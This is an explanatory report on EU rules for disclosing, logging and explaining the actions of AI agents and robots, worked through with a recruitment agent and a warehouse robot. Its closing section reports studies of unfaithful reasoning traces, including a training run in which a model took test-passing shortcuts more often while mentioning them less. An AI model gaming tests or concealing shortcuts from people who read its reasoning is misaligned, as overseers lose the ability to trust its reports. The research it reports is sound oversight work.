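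The vendor must also mark the agent's text in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. This duty, under Article 50(2), has applied to older systems since 2 December 2026. It covers content that people will see, but not the agent's reasoning or its clicks in a browser. The candidate cannot see a machine-readable mark, so it does not replace the visible notice.

In the EU, the vendor must disclose that people are interacting with an AI, whereas the Illinois rule on AI in recruitment places the duty on the employer. The EU approach should be more reliable for small employers, because the notice comes with the product. However, an employer that builds its own agent may count as the provider, in which case it must write the notice itself.

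### When the AI is obvious

No notice is necessary if a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. The European Commission limits this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, but a helpdesk chatbot does not, because customers may think a person wrote the replies. A provider also cannot rely on people's general awareness that chatbots exist.

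Visible mechanical parts make it more obvious that a physical system is AI, and a close imitation of a living thing makes it less obvious. The Commission's clearest example is a robotic companion pet that looks and behaves very much like a real animal, whose provider must disclose what it is. Tones alone are not sufficient notice, so the provider might use a spoken message and a label on the collar. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for AI companions and for systems that deal with vulnerable people. In a care home, each reminder could upset a resident with dementia who is attached to the pet.

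Article 50(1) does not cover traditional industrial robots in closed settings, because they are not meant to interact with people. The guidelines list humanoid robots and cobots (robots that work alongside people) among the systems it does cover. However, AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a machine now falls outside Article 50.

Article 50(1) is hardest to apply to robots that people meet by chance, such as a delivery robot on a pavement. Filming passers-by does not trigger it, because a system that only collects data passively does not interact with anyone. If the robot asks someone to let it pass, it probably does interact. It is obviously a machine, but the passer-by may not know whether the voice comes from an AI system or a remote human operator, so a cautious provider would include a notice.

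If the exception applies, it removes the whole duty, including any duty to say who operates the robot. This is a poor result for passers-by, who can see that it is a robot but don't know whom to call if it blocks a wheelchair ramp. Printing the operator's name and telephone number on the robot would solve this cheaply.

Passers-by get more protection if the robot analyses them. A shop whose robot estimates customers' ages or moods must tell everyone exposed to this analysis that it is happening, including people who never speak to the robot. The shop need not explain why it makes the estimates, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

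| | Chatbot on a shop's website | Agent that emails a stranger | Robot in a public place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the contact | The customer | The agent | Often nobody, because the person just happens to be there |
| Whether the AI is obvious | Usually not | Usually not | Often, unless the robot is lifelike or may have a remote operator |
| A suitable notice | A greeting and a label near the text box | A label at the top that also names the sender | A spoken statement and the operator's name on the robot |
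| What the person can do | Leave, or ask for a human | Ignore the message | Walk around it, if there is room |

### Identifying an agent to machines and authorities

Article 50(1) does not cover exchanges between machines that no person sees. When the recruitment agent visits the networking site, the article does not require the vendor to notify the site, although the site's own terms may. Several other ways of identifying agents exist or are under discussion, and their legal force varies widely.

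The EU database of high-risk systems has the firmest legal basis. Once the Annex III rules apply, the recruitment agent's vendor will have to register itself and the product before selling it. Public authorities that use such systems must also register, but private employers need not. The database therefore identifies the product, but not the company using it or the particular agent that wrote to a candidate. The candidate could look up the product only if she knew its name. The registration duty covers only Annex III uses, so it does not apply to the warehouse robot's safety AI.

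The European Commission suggests but does not require identifying individual agents with EU Digital Identity Wallets, which can hold electronic proof of an agent's identity and of what it is allowed to do. Some developers already use a technical standard called HTTP Message Signatures. The agent's software attaches a digital signature to each web request, and the website checks it against the developer's published public key.

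*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes government efforts to make AI agents identifiable. Singapore's IMDA wants organisations to track individual agents and establish who is accountable for each. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, declared capabilities and compliance certificates.

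| Mechanism | What others can learn | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU database | The high-risk product and its provider | Law, with effect for Annex III systems from December 2027 |
| EU Digital Identity Wallets | An agent's identity and authority | The wallets have a basis in law; their use for agents is a suggestion |
| HTTP Message Signatures | Which developer's agent sent a request | Voluntary technical standard |
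| IMDA's identity measures | Who is accountable for each agent | Guidance |
| NIST's work on agent identity | How to identify agents and authorise their actions | Voluntary work in progress |
| China's registration platform | Developer, capabilities, certification | Proposed in official guidance |

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that commercial credentials show who an agent is and what it can access, but not the scope of its authority or who bears the loss if the agent exceeds that authority. For example, the networking site might confirm that the recruitment agent belongs to Example Logistics, but not whether the agent is allowed to buy a premium subscription.

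### What developers publish about their agents

The best evidence on developers' openness comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They searched public sources up to 31 December 2025 for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents (12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms). They found nothing for 17% of all entries and 56% of those on safety (135 of 240). Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and the search found no information on outside testing for 23. Only four agents had safety documentation specific to the agent rather than to its underlying model.

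Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing by default that 21 of the agents they studied were AI. Seven agents had stable published identifiers that websites could check. Six agents imitated an ordinary person's browser traffic, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests. Business platforms generally left disclosure to their customers. This approach may no longer be lawful in the EU where the platform company is itself the agent's provider.

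These figures measure what developers publish, so an agent with no documented disclosure might still identify itself in practice. The researchers did not test the agents, and only four companies gave substantive comments. The index also describes the market seven months before Article 50 applied, so it is most useful as a baseline. The 2025 edition is the latest on the AI Agent Index website. An edition covering late 2026 would be more useful for judging whether the law has changed anything.

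### Do notices and identifiers help?

One objection is that people stop reading notices they see too often, as many have with cookie banners. The European Commission acknowledges this risk of "banner blindness" and reasonably prefers one prominent notice in ordinary cases. But it recommends more frequent notices for the person instructing an agent, at key steps and at every new interaction. A recruiter who uses the agent every day already knows that it is AI, and would learn more from a notice that something had changed, for example that the shortlist now relied on another company's agent.

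Identifiers have a more serious drawback, because a website could use a permanent identifier to link everything a person's agent does. Naming the person behind the agent can also be intrusive. If someone's personal agent phones pharmacies to ask which ones stock an HIV medicine, the guidelines, read literally, would have it give the person's name on every call. A company like Example Logistics has no comparable claim to privacy. It would be better to require companies to name themselves and to let private individuals use a credential showing that an accountable person exists, with the name available only to an authority with good reason to ask.

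Websites can also use identification to keep agents out. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action because Perplexity's Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Developers have less reason to identify their agents if websites then block them. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) therefore proposes requiring agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and requiring platforms to be open about blocking agents or degrading their service. This seems fairer than requiring openness from agents alone, but it is an academic proposal with no legal force.

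The strongest objection to disclosure is that it gives people no control over the AI system. A candidate can ignore the agent's email, but Article 50 gives her no right to a human recruiter. If the agent rejects her based on her profile alone, it never interacts with her, so Article 50(1) does not entitle her to know. Proper disclosure also does not make a system lawful. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026), for example, calls transparency necessary but not sufficient for systems that read people's emotions.

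The disclosure duty is still worth having because it takes little effort to meet and other rights depend on it. Anyone who believes a provider has broken Article 50 can complain to the national authority, and a candidate who knows that an agent ranked her can ask the employer to explain the result. But disclosure mostly reaches people the agent contacts, and those it rejects without contacting may have more reason to complain.

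## Recording what the system did

An employer can explain why its agent rejected a candidate only if it still has a record of what the agent did. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems such as the recruitment agent to produce this record automatically, and both the vendor and the employer will have to keep it.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, as currently worded, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The logs must help people notice risks and substantial modifications, and must let the provider monitor the system after sale and the deployer monitor it in use.

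The Act lists required log fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The recruitment agent's vendor has no such list, so it has to work out which events to log.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for at least six months, and for longer if the system's purpose requires it. Other EU or national law can change the minimum.

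Six months seems a short time to keep a hiring system's logs. The vendor must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, so an investigator might find a full description of how the agent should have worked but no record of how it treated a particular candidate. In France, people can sue an employer for discrimination up to five years after they discover it. The employer may have to prove that it did not discriminate, so it has its own reasons to keep the relevant logs for longer than six months.

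### Two unfinished standards

Two draft standards should fill in the detail, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how they fit together. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, provides the technical foundation. The European standard, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and links it to the AI Act, so companies that follow the European standard could eventually be presumed to comply with the Act.

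ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, went out for comment on 28 May, and its catalogue entry lists publication for 30 May 2027. CEN and CENELEC (2025) had aimed to make the AI Act standards available by the end of 2026. If the new date holds, vendors will have about six months to apply the standard before the high-risk rules start. Neither draft gives a presumption of compliance yet.

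The European draft has also narrowed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a January version that covered logging, transparency and human oversight, but the May version covers only logging.

For Article 12, CEN defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how a system was functioning. The reconstruction must be detailed enough for an authority or the provider to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log that meets this requirement could still be useless to a rejected candidate, because it might show that the correct version was ranking candidates as intended without showing why it ranked her last.

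Other parts of the draft would help her more. Its definition of an event includes an expected change that does not happen, such as a review that nobody carried out. If harm could be irreversible, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it. If a lost job counts as irreversible harm, this could mean keeping hiring logs for years, because candidates may discover discrimination only when someone compares many outcomes.

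CEN's *Artificial intelligence*, the European edition of the draft ISO/IEC 24970, sets out what should trigger a log entry, including software errors, user requests, automated checks for bias or drift, and human interventions. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from a German technology association, shows that much of the required log content concerns errors: their codes and severity, the failed operation, retries and recovery steps.

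This helps when a tool crashes, but an agent can discriminate without any software error. In the search that excluded older candidates by graduation year, every tool call succeeded. An automated bias check might have produced an entry, but only if someone had set it up to look at age. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running.

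### Why inputs and outputs are not enough for an agent

The vendor of a CV-scoring model can usually investigate a disputed score if it has the CV, the score, the time and the model version. It can rerun the CV through the same version, then change one detail at a time to see what affects the score.

Running an agent again may not reproduce what happened. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent can take different steps each time it does the same task, and that a task can involve anything from a handful of steps to thousands. The websites and databases it used may also have changed. The agent's final output doesn't show everything it did either. For example, a shortlist of ten names contains nothing about the people the agent rejected.

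Some violations are also visible only in a sequence of actions. An agent may be allowed to read a customer database and to send emails outside the company, but doing one after the other could leak data. In a finance example from Kaptein and colleagues, an advisory agent reads confidential information about a deal and then gives a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule by itself, so an investigator would need both agents' records to find the problem. The paper reports no experiments and its authors have links to a vendor, but the point about sequences doesn't depend on either.

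An agent's log therefore needs an entry for each action. The entry should contain the instruction the agent was following, the versions of the model and policy (the rules on what the agent may do), the tool call, the permission it used, the result, any human approval and the effect outside the system. The AI Act does not list these fields, but a vendor could hardly identify an agent's risks, as Article 12 requires, without recording its actions. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced.

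The permission field should also show who granted the permission. Sirkkavaara, in *Article 14 at runtime* (2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, defends recording a decision and a reason for every consequential action. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, replied that the more fundamental question is why someone gave the agent a risky combination of permissions. Sirkkavaara, who develops a tool for this kind of logging, answered that outsiders cannot check the justification without seeing what the agent did with its permissions. Linking each action to the person who authorised it would help with both questions.

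### A wrongful rejection, step by step

Suppose the recruiter tells the agent to shortlist ten warehouse managers with a valid reach-truck licence. The agent runs on model version 4.1 under policy version 12, which lets it reject candidates without approval if they lack an essential qualification. After candidate C-0417 replies to the agent's message, the agent takes four actions. The table leaves out the instruction and versions because they are the same for each action.

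| Time | Tool call | Permission used | Result | Human approval | Effect outside the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | Read the reply from C-0417 | Mailbox: read | She writes that she has had the licence since 2019 | Not required | None |
| 09:14:05 | Look her up in the licence register | Register: search | Error: service unavailable | Not required | The register's operator may receive her details |
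| 09:14:07 | Set "valid licence" to "no" | Applicant database: write | Saved | Not required | Her record is now wrong |
| 09:14:09 | Send a rejection | Mailbox: send | Delivered | Not required under policy 12 | She receives the rejection |

The second entry shows the cause. The register was unavailable, and the agent treated the lack of an answer as proof that she had no licence.

Suppose the vendor had saved space by logging each tool call but not its result. The log would show a search followed by a "no", as it would for a candidate without a licence. The employer could repeat the search the next day and find a valid licence, but someone might have updated the register overnight. Without the result field, nobody could trace the cause, and the vendor would not learn that its agent mishandles failed searches.

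The companies can use the other fields to decide what to change. The policy version shows why nobody reviewed the rejection, and the permission field shows that the employer could prevent a repeat by removing the agent's right to send rejections. The reasoning trace might also show why the model interpreted the error as it did, although such traces are not always reliable.

### What machines and vehicles must record

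The Commission has not yet written the machinery rules that will reflect Article 12 for a robot's safety AI, but the Machinery Regulation already has some narrower rules on records, which apply from January 2027.

If a machine has self-evolving behaviour, its control system must allow data to be recorded on how its safety software makes safety-related decisions. The control systems of machines more generally, including those with fixed software, must allow logging of interventions and of each version of safety software uploaded after sale. Machines must also collect evidence of legitimate and illegitimate changes to their software.

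These records would help the worker whose wrist the robot broke after an update. The version log would identify the software, and the decision data might show whether the robot had detected anyone nearby. But if the model's parameters were fixed and a court read "self-evolving" narrowly, the manufacturer might not have had to enable the recording of decisions.

The worker could also sue too late to obtain the decision data, because the Machinery Regulation requires it to be kept for only one year, while the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to start a case. The regulation also provides for both kinds of record exclusively so that manufacturers can demonstrate compliance to a national authority, so a manufacturer might argue that a court cannot order it to disclose the records to the worker. That argument may well fail, because the directive gives courts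 a general power to order disclosure of relevant evidence, but the legislators could easily have settled the point.

Vehicle law is more specific. New cars and vans in the EU must have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from about five seconds before a crash until just after it. In 2024, the US regulator decided to extend the pre-crash period from 5 to 20 seconds for vehicles that have a recorder. Under UN rules, the recorder saves its data when, for example, an airbag fires or the car's speed changes by more than 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A car can hit a cyclist without slowing that sharply, so some serious collisions may leave no record.

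An event data recorder does not necessarily show whether a person or the software was driving. UN rules therefore require cars with automated lane-keeping to have a second recorder, which logs when the system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or has a severe failure. These entries help establish whether the driver or the system was in control, but investigators usually need sensor data to find out why a car failed to react to a pedestrian. A mandatory Chinese standard for similar recorders took effect in January 2026.

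| Record | Who has the main duty | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system under the AI Act | Provider and deployer, for the logs each controls | At least six months |
| Safety decisions of a self-evolving machine | Manufacturer | One year after collection |
| Interventions and safety software versions of a machine | Manufacturer | Five years after the upload |
| Crash data of a car | Manufacturer, which must fit the recorder | No general period; the data stays in the vehicle |
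| Automated-driving events of a car | Manufacturer, which must fit the recorder | Room for 2,500 entries, or about six months of use |

### How much a robot should record

Suppose the warehouse robot has six cameras, each taking 30 full-HD images a second. One uncompressed image takes up 1,920 × 1,080 pixels × 3 bytes, or 6.2 megabytes (MB). The six cameras produce about 1.1 gigabytes (GB) a second, or 64 terabytes (TB) in a 16-hour working day. Compressing the video to 5 megabits a second per camera would reduce this to 216 GB a day.

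The manufacturer could instead save video only around certain triggers. The robot keeps the last 30 seconds in memory that it constantly overwrites. When something triggers a recording, it saves those 30 seconds and the next 30. The table assumes 40 triggers a day and a separate log of decisions and commands that adds ten 500-byte entries a second.

| What the robot saves | Per day | Over six months |
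|---|---|---|
| All video, uncompressed | 64 TB | 11,700 TB |
| All video, compressed | 216 GB | 39 TB |
| Compressed video around 40 triggers | 9 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Decisions and commands, without video | 0.3 GB | 0.05 TB |

A fleet of 50 robots would need about 2,000 TB to store all its compressed video for six months, but only about 80 TB to store just the clips. CEN notes that logging can also reduce an AI system's performance, which matters for a robot that has a fraction of a second to react. Compressed video also differs slightly from the images the model received, so rerunning the model on it may not reproduce a detection error exactly.

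Recording around triggers can leave out important events because the robot may not detect them. If its AI fails to recognise a worker and the arm narrowly misses her, the AI won't save the video. At least some triggers should therefore come from equipment that doesn't depend on the AI, such as a separate scanner, a force sensor or a button that workers can press after a near miss. Triggers also do little to reveal gradual changes, such as a robot passing slightly closer to people each month.

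A sensible compromise is to record decisions, commands and software versions continuously, save video around triggers, and add a few random clips of normal work for comparison. This would need less than a tenth of the storage that continuous compressed video needs, and would still show what the robot did when no trigger fired.

### Split logs, clocks and tampering

Even a detailed log may cover only part of what happened. In the rejected candidate's case, the vendor might hold the tool calls and the model's developer might hold the exchanges with the model. The employer might hold the mailbox, and the register's operator might hold the record of the failed search. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only logs under the provider's or deployer's control, so they would not necessarily require the register's operator to keep its record. Article 21 gives authorities access to a provider's logs only if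 the provider controls them.

The written agreement that Article 25 requires between the vendor and its tool suppliers could close some of the gap by specifying which logs they keep and share. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for such agreements, which would especially help small vendors. The companies also need a way to match their records. The simplest way is for the agent to attach the same identifier to every request in a task, so that each company can store it with its own entry.

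Matching records is harder if the companies' clocks show different times. If the mail server's clock were five seconds slow, its records would show the rejection going out at 09:14:04, a second before the agent searched the register. An investigator might conclude that the search had nothing to do with the rejection. Smaller errors matter for machines. A robot arm moving at one metre a second travels 10 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so an error that small could change whether it seemed to brake before or after it touched someone. Companies can synchronise their clocks automatically, and numbering the entries preserves the order within each log even when the times are wrong.

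Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* notes that the AI Act does not expressly require logs to be tamper-proof. But an employer that can edit its own log will find it harder to convince anyone that the log is accurate. A court can still compare the log with other evidence, so the article goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it unnoticed.

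The article proposes signing each entry with a cryptographic key that the agent does not hold and storing the entry where the agent cannot reach it. Its author also builds a tool that does this. Each signature depends on the previous one, so changing an old entry visibly breaks the chain. However, a company that controls both the key and the storage could rewrite the whole chain. It can guard against suspicion of doing so by regularly giving an outside party a copy of the latest signature. The chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded every action.

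### Keeping evidence while minimising personal data

EU data protection law requires companies to collect only the personal data they need and to keep it no longer than necessary, and the AI Act leaves those rules in place. Its logging duty should give companies a legal basis for storing for six months the data Article 12 requires, but it does not justify storing everything an agent reads. The recruitment agent may read thousands of profiles, mostly of people who never applied, and some replies may mention a pregnancy or an illness.

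If the vendor deletes all personal data about candidates to protect their privacy, it may also delete evidence that the agent discriminated against them. For example, to find out whether a search excluded older candidates, an investigator needs some information about the ages of the people it left out.

Companies can reduce the conflict by deciding field by field what to keep. The example log uses a code instead of the candidate's name, and the employer can store the key to the codes separately and let only a few people access it. The employer could also replace her full reply with the one fact the agent used. The error message from the register contains nothing private, so the employer has little reason to delete it. The employer could keep counts by age group of the people a search excluded, rather than their profiles. Those counts would reveal a pattern, but they would not help one of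 those people prove what happened to her.

Deleting someone's data from a tamper-proof log can break the chain that links its entries. The usual solution is to keep the personal data outside the chain and include only a digital fingerprint, computed from the data and a random secret. The company can later delete the data and the secret without breaking the chain.

Physical systems raise the same conflict with cameras. Blurring workers' faces protects their privacy, but it may alter the part of the image that explains why a robot failed to detect someone. Recording only around trigger events reduces footage of ordinary work, and restricting access reduces the temptation to use the remaining footage to check how fast people are working. EU rules for event data recorders go further and prohibit the recorders from storing information that identifies the owner or the individual vehicle. This works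 for a crash because investigators usually have the car. A candidate's log, however, needs some link to her, or nobody could find the entries about her rejection.

Detailed logs can also reveal how the people who supervise a system work. An entry showing that a recruiter approved 50 rejections in two minutes is good evidence that the human review was superficial, but such entries also let the employer monitor the recruiter's pace all day. Wehrung warns that recording and escalating every action could become a regime of permanent suspicion, and compares it to regulating banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Sirkkavaara replies that banks do score every transaction for risk, but send only a small fraction to a person for review. Employers could similarly limit their use of approval records by examining them only after a complaint or in occasional samples, and by agreeing with staff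 in advance not to use them for routine performance reviews.

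## Explaining why the system acted

A complete log can show that the recruitment agent filtered candidates by graduation year without showing why. The employer needs to know how far it can rely on the shortlist, a candidate may want to challenge her exclusion, and an investigator must find out whether the employer's stated reasons are true. EU law addresses these needs in separate provisions, and an explanation that satisfies one may be useless for another.

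### What the law requires, and for whom

Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include the system's limitations and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. The recruitment agent's provider should therefore tell the employer in the instructions that the agent narrows any search returning more than 500 people.

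Article 13 concerns deployers and does not require an explanation of each decision. In *TRACE*, Pathak (2026) misreads it as requiring high-risk systems, since August 2026, to explain individual decisions on demand to regulators and affected people. The date is also wrong for the recruitment agent, whose high-risk duties start in December 2027. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that the Act treats explainability as a key principle but prescribes no specific techniques for achieving it.

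Article 86 lets people ask a deployer to explain a decision it based on the output of any Annex III system except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, so a candidate whom a recruiter rejected after reading an agent's ranking could use it once the high-risk rules apply.

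Data protection law already gives people a similar right, but only for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation, in a form they could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

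The ruling matters for agents because an employer might explain an agent's decision to a candidate by sending her a list of forty tool calls. The Court considers such a step-by-step description inadequate.

In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had already held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. If the recruiter almost always follows the agent's ranking, the ranking may therefore count as a "solely automated" decision even though a person approves it.

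No single article gives investigators a right to a testable account of what happened, so they have to put one together from the logs, the technical documentation and whatever an authority or court can order a company to disclose. Verma and colleagues distinguish such an account from explainability, saying that outsiders with the necessary records and access can assess a system against a standard even if nobody can explain how its model works.

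| Legal demand | Who receives the answer | Systems covered | Does it cover a robot's physical action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output the deployer can interpret (Article 13) | Deployer | High-risk AI systems | For a surgical robot's safety AI, from August 2028; for a machine's, once the Commission adds matching rules |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Person affected | Annex III systems, except critical infrastructure | No |
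| Meaningful information about the logic (data protection law) | Person affected | Any system that makes significant decisions by automated means alone | Probably not |
| Account that can be tested (various powers) | Authority, court or investigator | Depends on the power | Yes, as far as records exist |

A worker hit by the warehouse robot therefore has no clear right to ask the operator why the arm moved. The robot's safety AI is not an Annex III system, and swinging an arm is hard to describe as a decision the operator made about the worker. The worker would have to get the reasons through an accident investigation or a lawsuit. But if the operator dismissed someone because the robot's software recorded that they restocked shelves slowly, Article 86 would cover the dismissal as an employment decision.

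Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further in one respect, because it requires federal departments to send a meaningful explanation whenever they refuse someone a benefit or service, except when the system has the lowest impact level. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria used, and the main factors behind the decision. This helps people who would not think to ask for one. But the directive binds only federal institutions, so unlike Article 86, it would not help a candidate rejected by a private employer's AI agent.

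An explanation on file does not prove compliance with any of these rules. Jenkins and colleagues argue that an explanation supports compliance only if it is faithful to what the system did, suits its audience and connects to a concrete duty, right or power to intervene. Faithfulness is the hardest of these conditions to establish for an agent because the usual explanation methods were developed for single predictions.

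### Why feature scores do not explain a sequence of actions

The best-known methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input feature contributed to one output. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a CV-scoring model gives an average applicant 50 points. Adding only a candidate's licence raises the score to 60, adding only her experience raises it to 54, and adding both raises it to 68. The licence is worth 10 points if SHAP adds it first and 14 if it adds it second, so SHAP credits it with the average, 12. Experience gets 6 in the same way, and the parts add up to the candidate's score (50 + 12 + 6 = 68).

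LIME makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. The changes are random, so LIME can explain the same prediction differently each time it runs, as Pathak notes.

Even for a static model, these methods do not always explain a decision well enough for an auditor. Pathak describes a fraud-detection model that processed 50,000 transactions a day with 98.46% accuracy. On the day of an audit, 23% of its decisions fell below the chosen threshold for explanation quality, and most of these involved large transactions. Pathak measures explanation quality by combining how much of a prediction the top features account for, whether SHAP and LIME agree, and whether similar cases get similar explanations over time. An explanation could pass all these checks and still be misleading.

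Agents create a further problem because the input to each step comes partly from earlier steps. When the recruitment agent chose the graduation filter, its input included the figure of 2,000 results from its own first search. A feature score might show that this number strongly influenced the choice, but it would not show whether the first search was sensible, what other filters the agent could have used or how the choice affected the final shortlist.

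*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested the difference. For the static case, the researchers trained two models to sort job advertisements into IT and non-IT jobs, changed the text slightly and checked whether the most important words stayed the same. The rankings were fairly stable for a simple model (a correlation of 0.86) and less so for a small neural network (0.61).

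The study then collected records of agents attempting 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web research tasks. Another AI model, which wasn't told whether the agent had succeeded, checked each record for six kinds of fault, such as choosing the wrong tool. In the airline tasks, the clearest sign of failure was losing track of the current state, for example by relying on an outdated booking. It appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 38% of runs with this fault and 74% without it.

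Finally, the researchers reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no features and applied SHAP to a model that predicted success from them. SHAP identified which faults mattered most across all runs. It could not show where a particular run went wrong, but reading the record of that run could.

The experiment is better evidence for the general point than for the exact figures. The samples were small, the agents used models from 2025, and the percentages for the airline tasks imply 31 successes, although the paper reports 28 elsewhere. A fault that often accompanies failure also may not have caused it. But the argument about SHAP hardly depends on the numbers, because reducing a run to six features removes the order of events, which an investigator needs.

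### Explaining the ranking and explaining the search

The recruitment agent shows how much depends on which step the employer explains. Suppose two candidates ask why they were not invited to an interview. One replied to the agent's message and came fourteenth in its ranking. The other dropped out of the search before the agent contacted anyone. Accurate answers might look like this:

> **To the candidate in fourteenth place:** The agent ranked you fourteenth of the 31 people who replied, and we interviewed the first ten. Your reach-truck licence counted in your favour, but having only two years of management experience counted against you. With four years, you would have been about eighth.

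> **To the candidate missing from the search:** The agent's first search found 2,000 people, including you. It is set up to narrow any search with more than 500 results, and it did so by keeping only people who graduated in the last five years. You graduated in 1998. The agent did not compare your experience with the vacancy.

Feature scores can help with the first answer, which the employer can check by changing the years of experience and running the ranking again. The second answer has to come from the record of the search, because the agent never gave that candidate a score. The employer can check it by repeating the search without the filter, although the website's results may have changed since.

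Only the second answer reveals possible age discrimination. An employer could fully explain the ranking of all 31 people without mentioning that the agent had already removed nearly everyone over 40. Jenkins and colleagues describe the same problem for supervisors, who may see only an agent's final output when the important event happened in an earlier tool call.

Her legal position is weaker than that of the candidate in fourteenth place. The employer might argue that it made no decision about her, so Article 86 does not apply. No court has decided the point, but choosing whom to consider is probably also a decision against everyone else, especially since the European Commission's draft guidelines treat the search for candidates as part of recruitment.

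The employer might also have no data about her to give her. If the networking site applied the filter itself and sent the agent only the names that passed, the employer could not tell whether she had been among the original 2,000. It could still describe the filter to anyone who asked, and a careful employer would do so.

Neither answer explains why the agent filtered by graduation year when it could have used licence or location. The most obvious place to look is the reasoning trace, the text the model wrote before it acted.

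### Reasoning traces as evidence

Suppose the trace reads: "Recruiter wants up-to-date skills. Recent graduates are more likely to have them. Filter by graduation year." This is good evidence of why the system acted only if the trace is faithful, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as reflecting the information that the model relied on to reach its answer. The trace is easy to read and could be persuasive even if it left out the real cause. A faithful trace can also contain bad reasoning.

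Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning trace is faithful by giving the model a hint, such as a suggested answer to an exam question, and seeing whether its answer changes. If it does, a faithful trace should mention the hint. *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found traces mentioned the hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where models used it. A candidate's age could similarly influence an employer's hiring agent without appearing in the trace.

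Another test is to change the trace and check whether the answer changes too, as it should if the trace determines the answer. *Project Ariadne* (2026) forced an agent to start from the premise that humans do not cause climate change. The agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity score of 0.97. The paper concludes that the trace was a justification after the fact. That conclusion is fair for this question, but the agent could easily answer the question from what it had learned in training, and ignoring a false premise is often desirable.

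Traces seem to influence a model's answer more when the model needs them to solve the problem. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes research in which the trace had more influence on problems that required heavy computation and in models trained specifically for reasoning. Larger models without that training tended to reach answers without relying on their traces. So a trace may be a more reliable explanation of how a model solved a complicated scheduling problem than of how it quickly judged whether someone seems "energetic", where a hidden bias is more likely.

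A trace can also contain reasoning that does not support the decision it ends with. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) finds that agents generally carried out the decisions they had stated but failed to draw the correct conclusions from their own reasoning. The decision stated at the end of a trace may therefore predict an agent's action more reliably than the reasoning before it explains that action.

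Training can make a trace less informative over time. To estimate this effect, Google analysed a small existing training run, not part of any production model, in which the training process could see and influence the model's written reasoning. The analysis looked at shortcuts, where the model earns a good score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by related terms in the trace, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4% (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026).

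If those signs are a good measure of actual shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, including 11 that the reasoning trace didn't mention, there were about 126 at the end, including 46 that it didn't mention. Anyone monitoring only the trace would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions.

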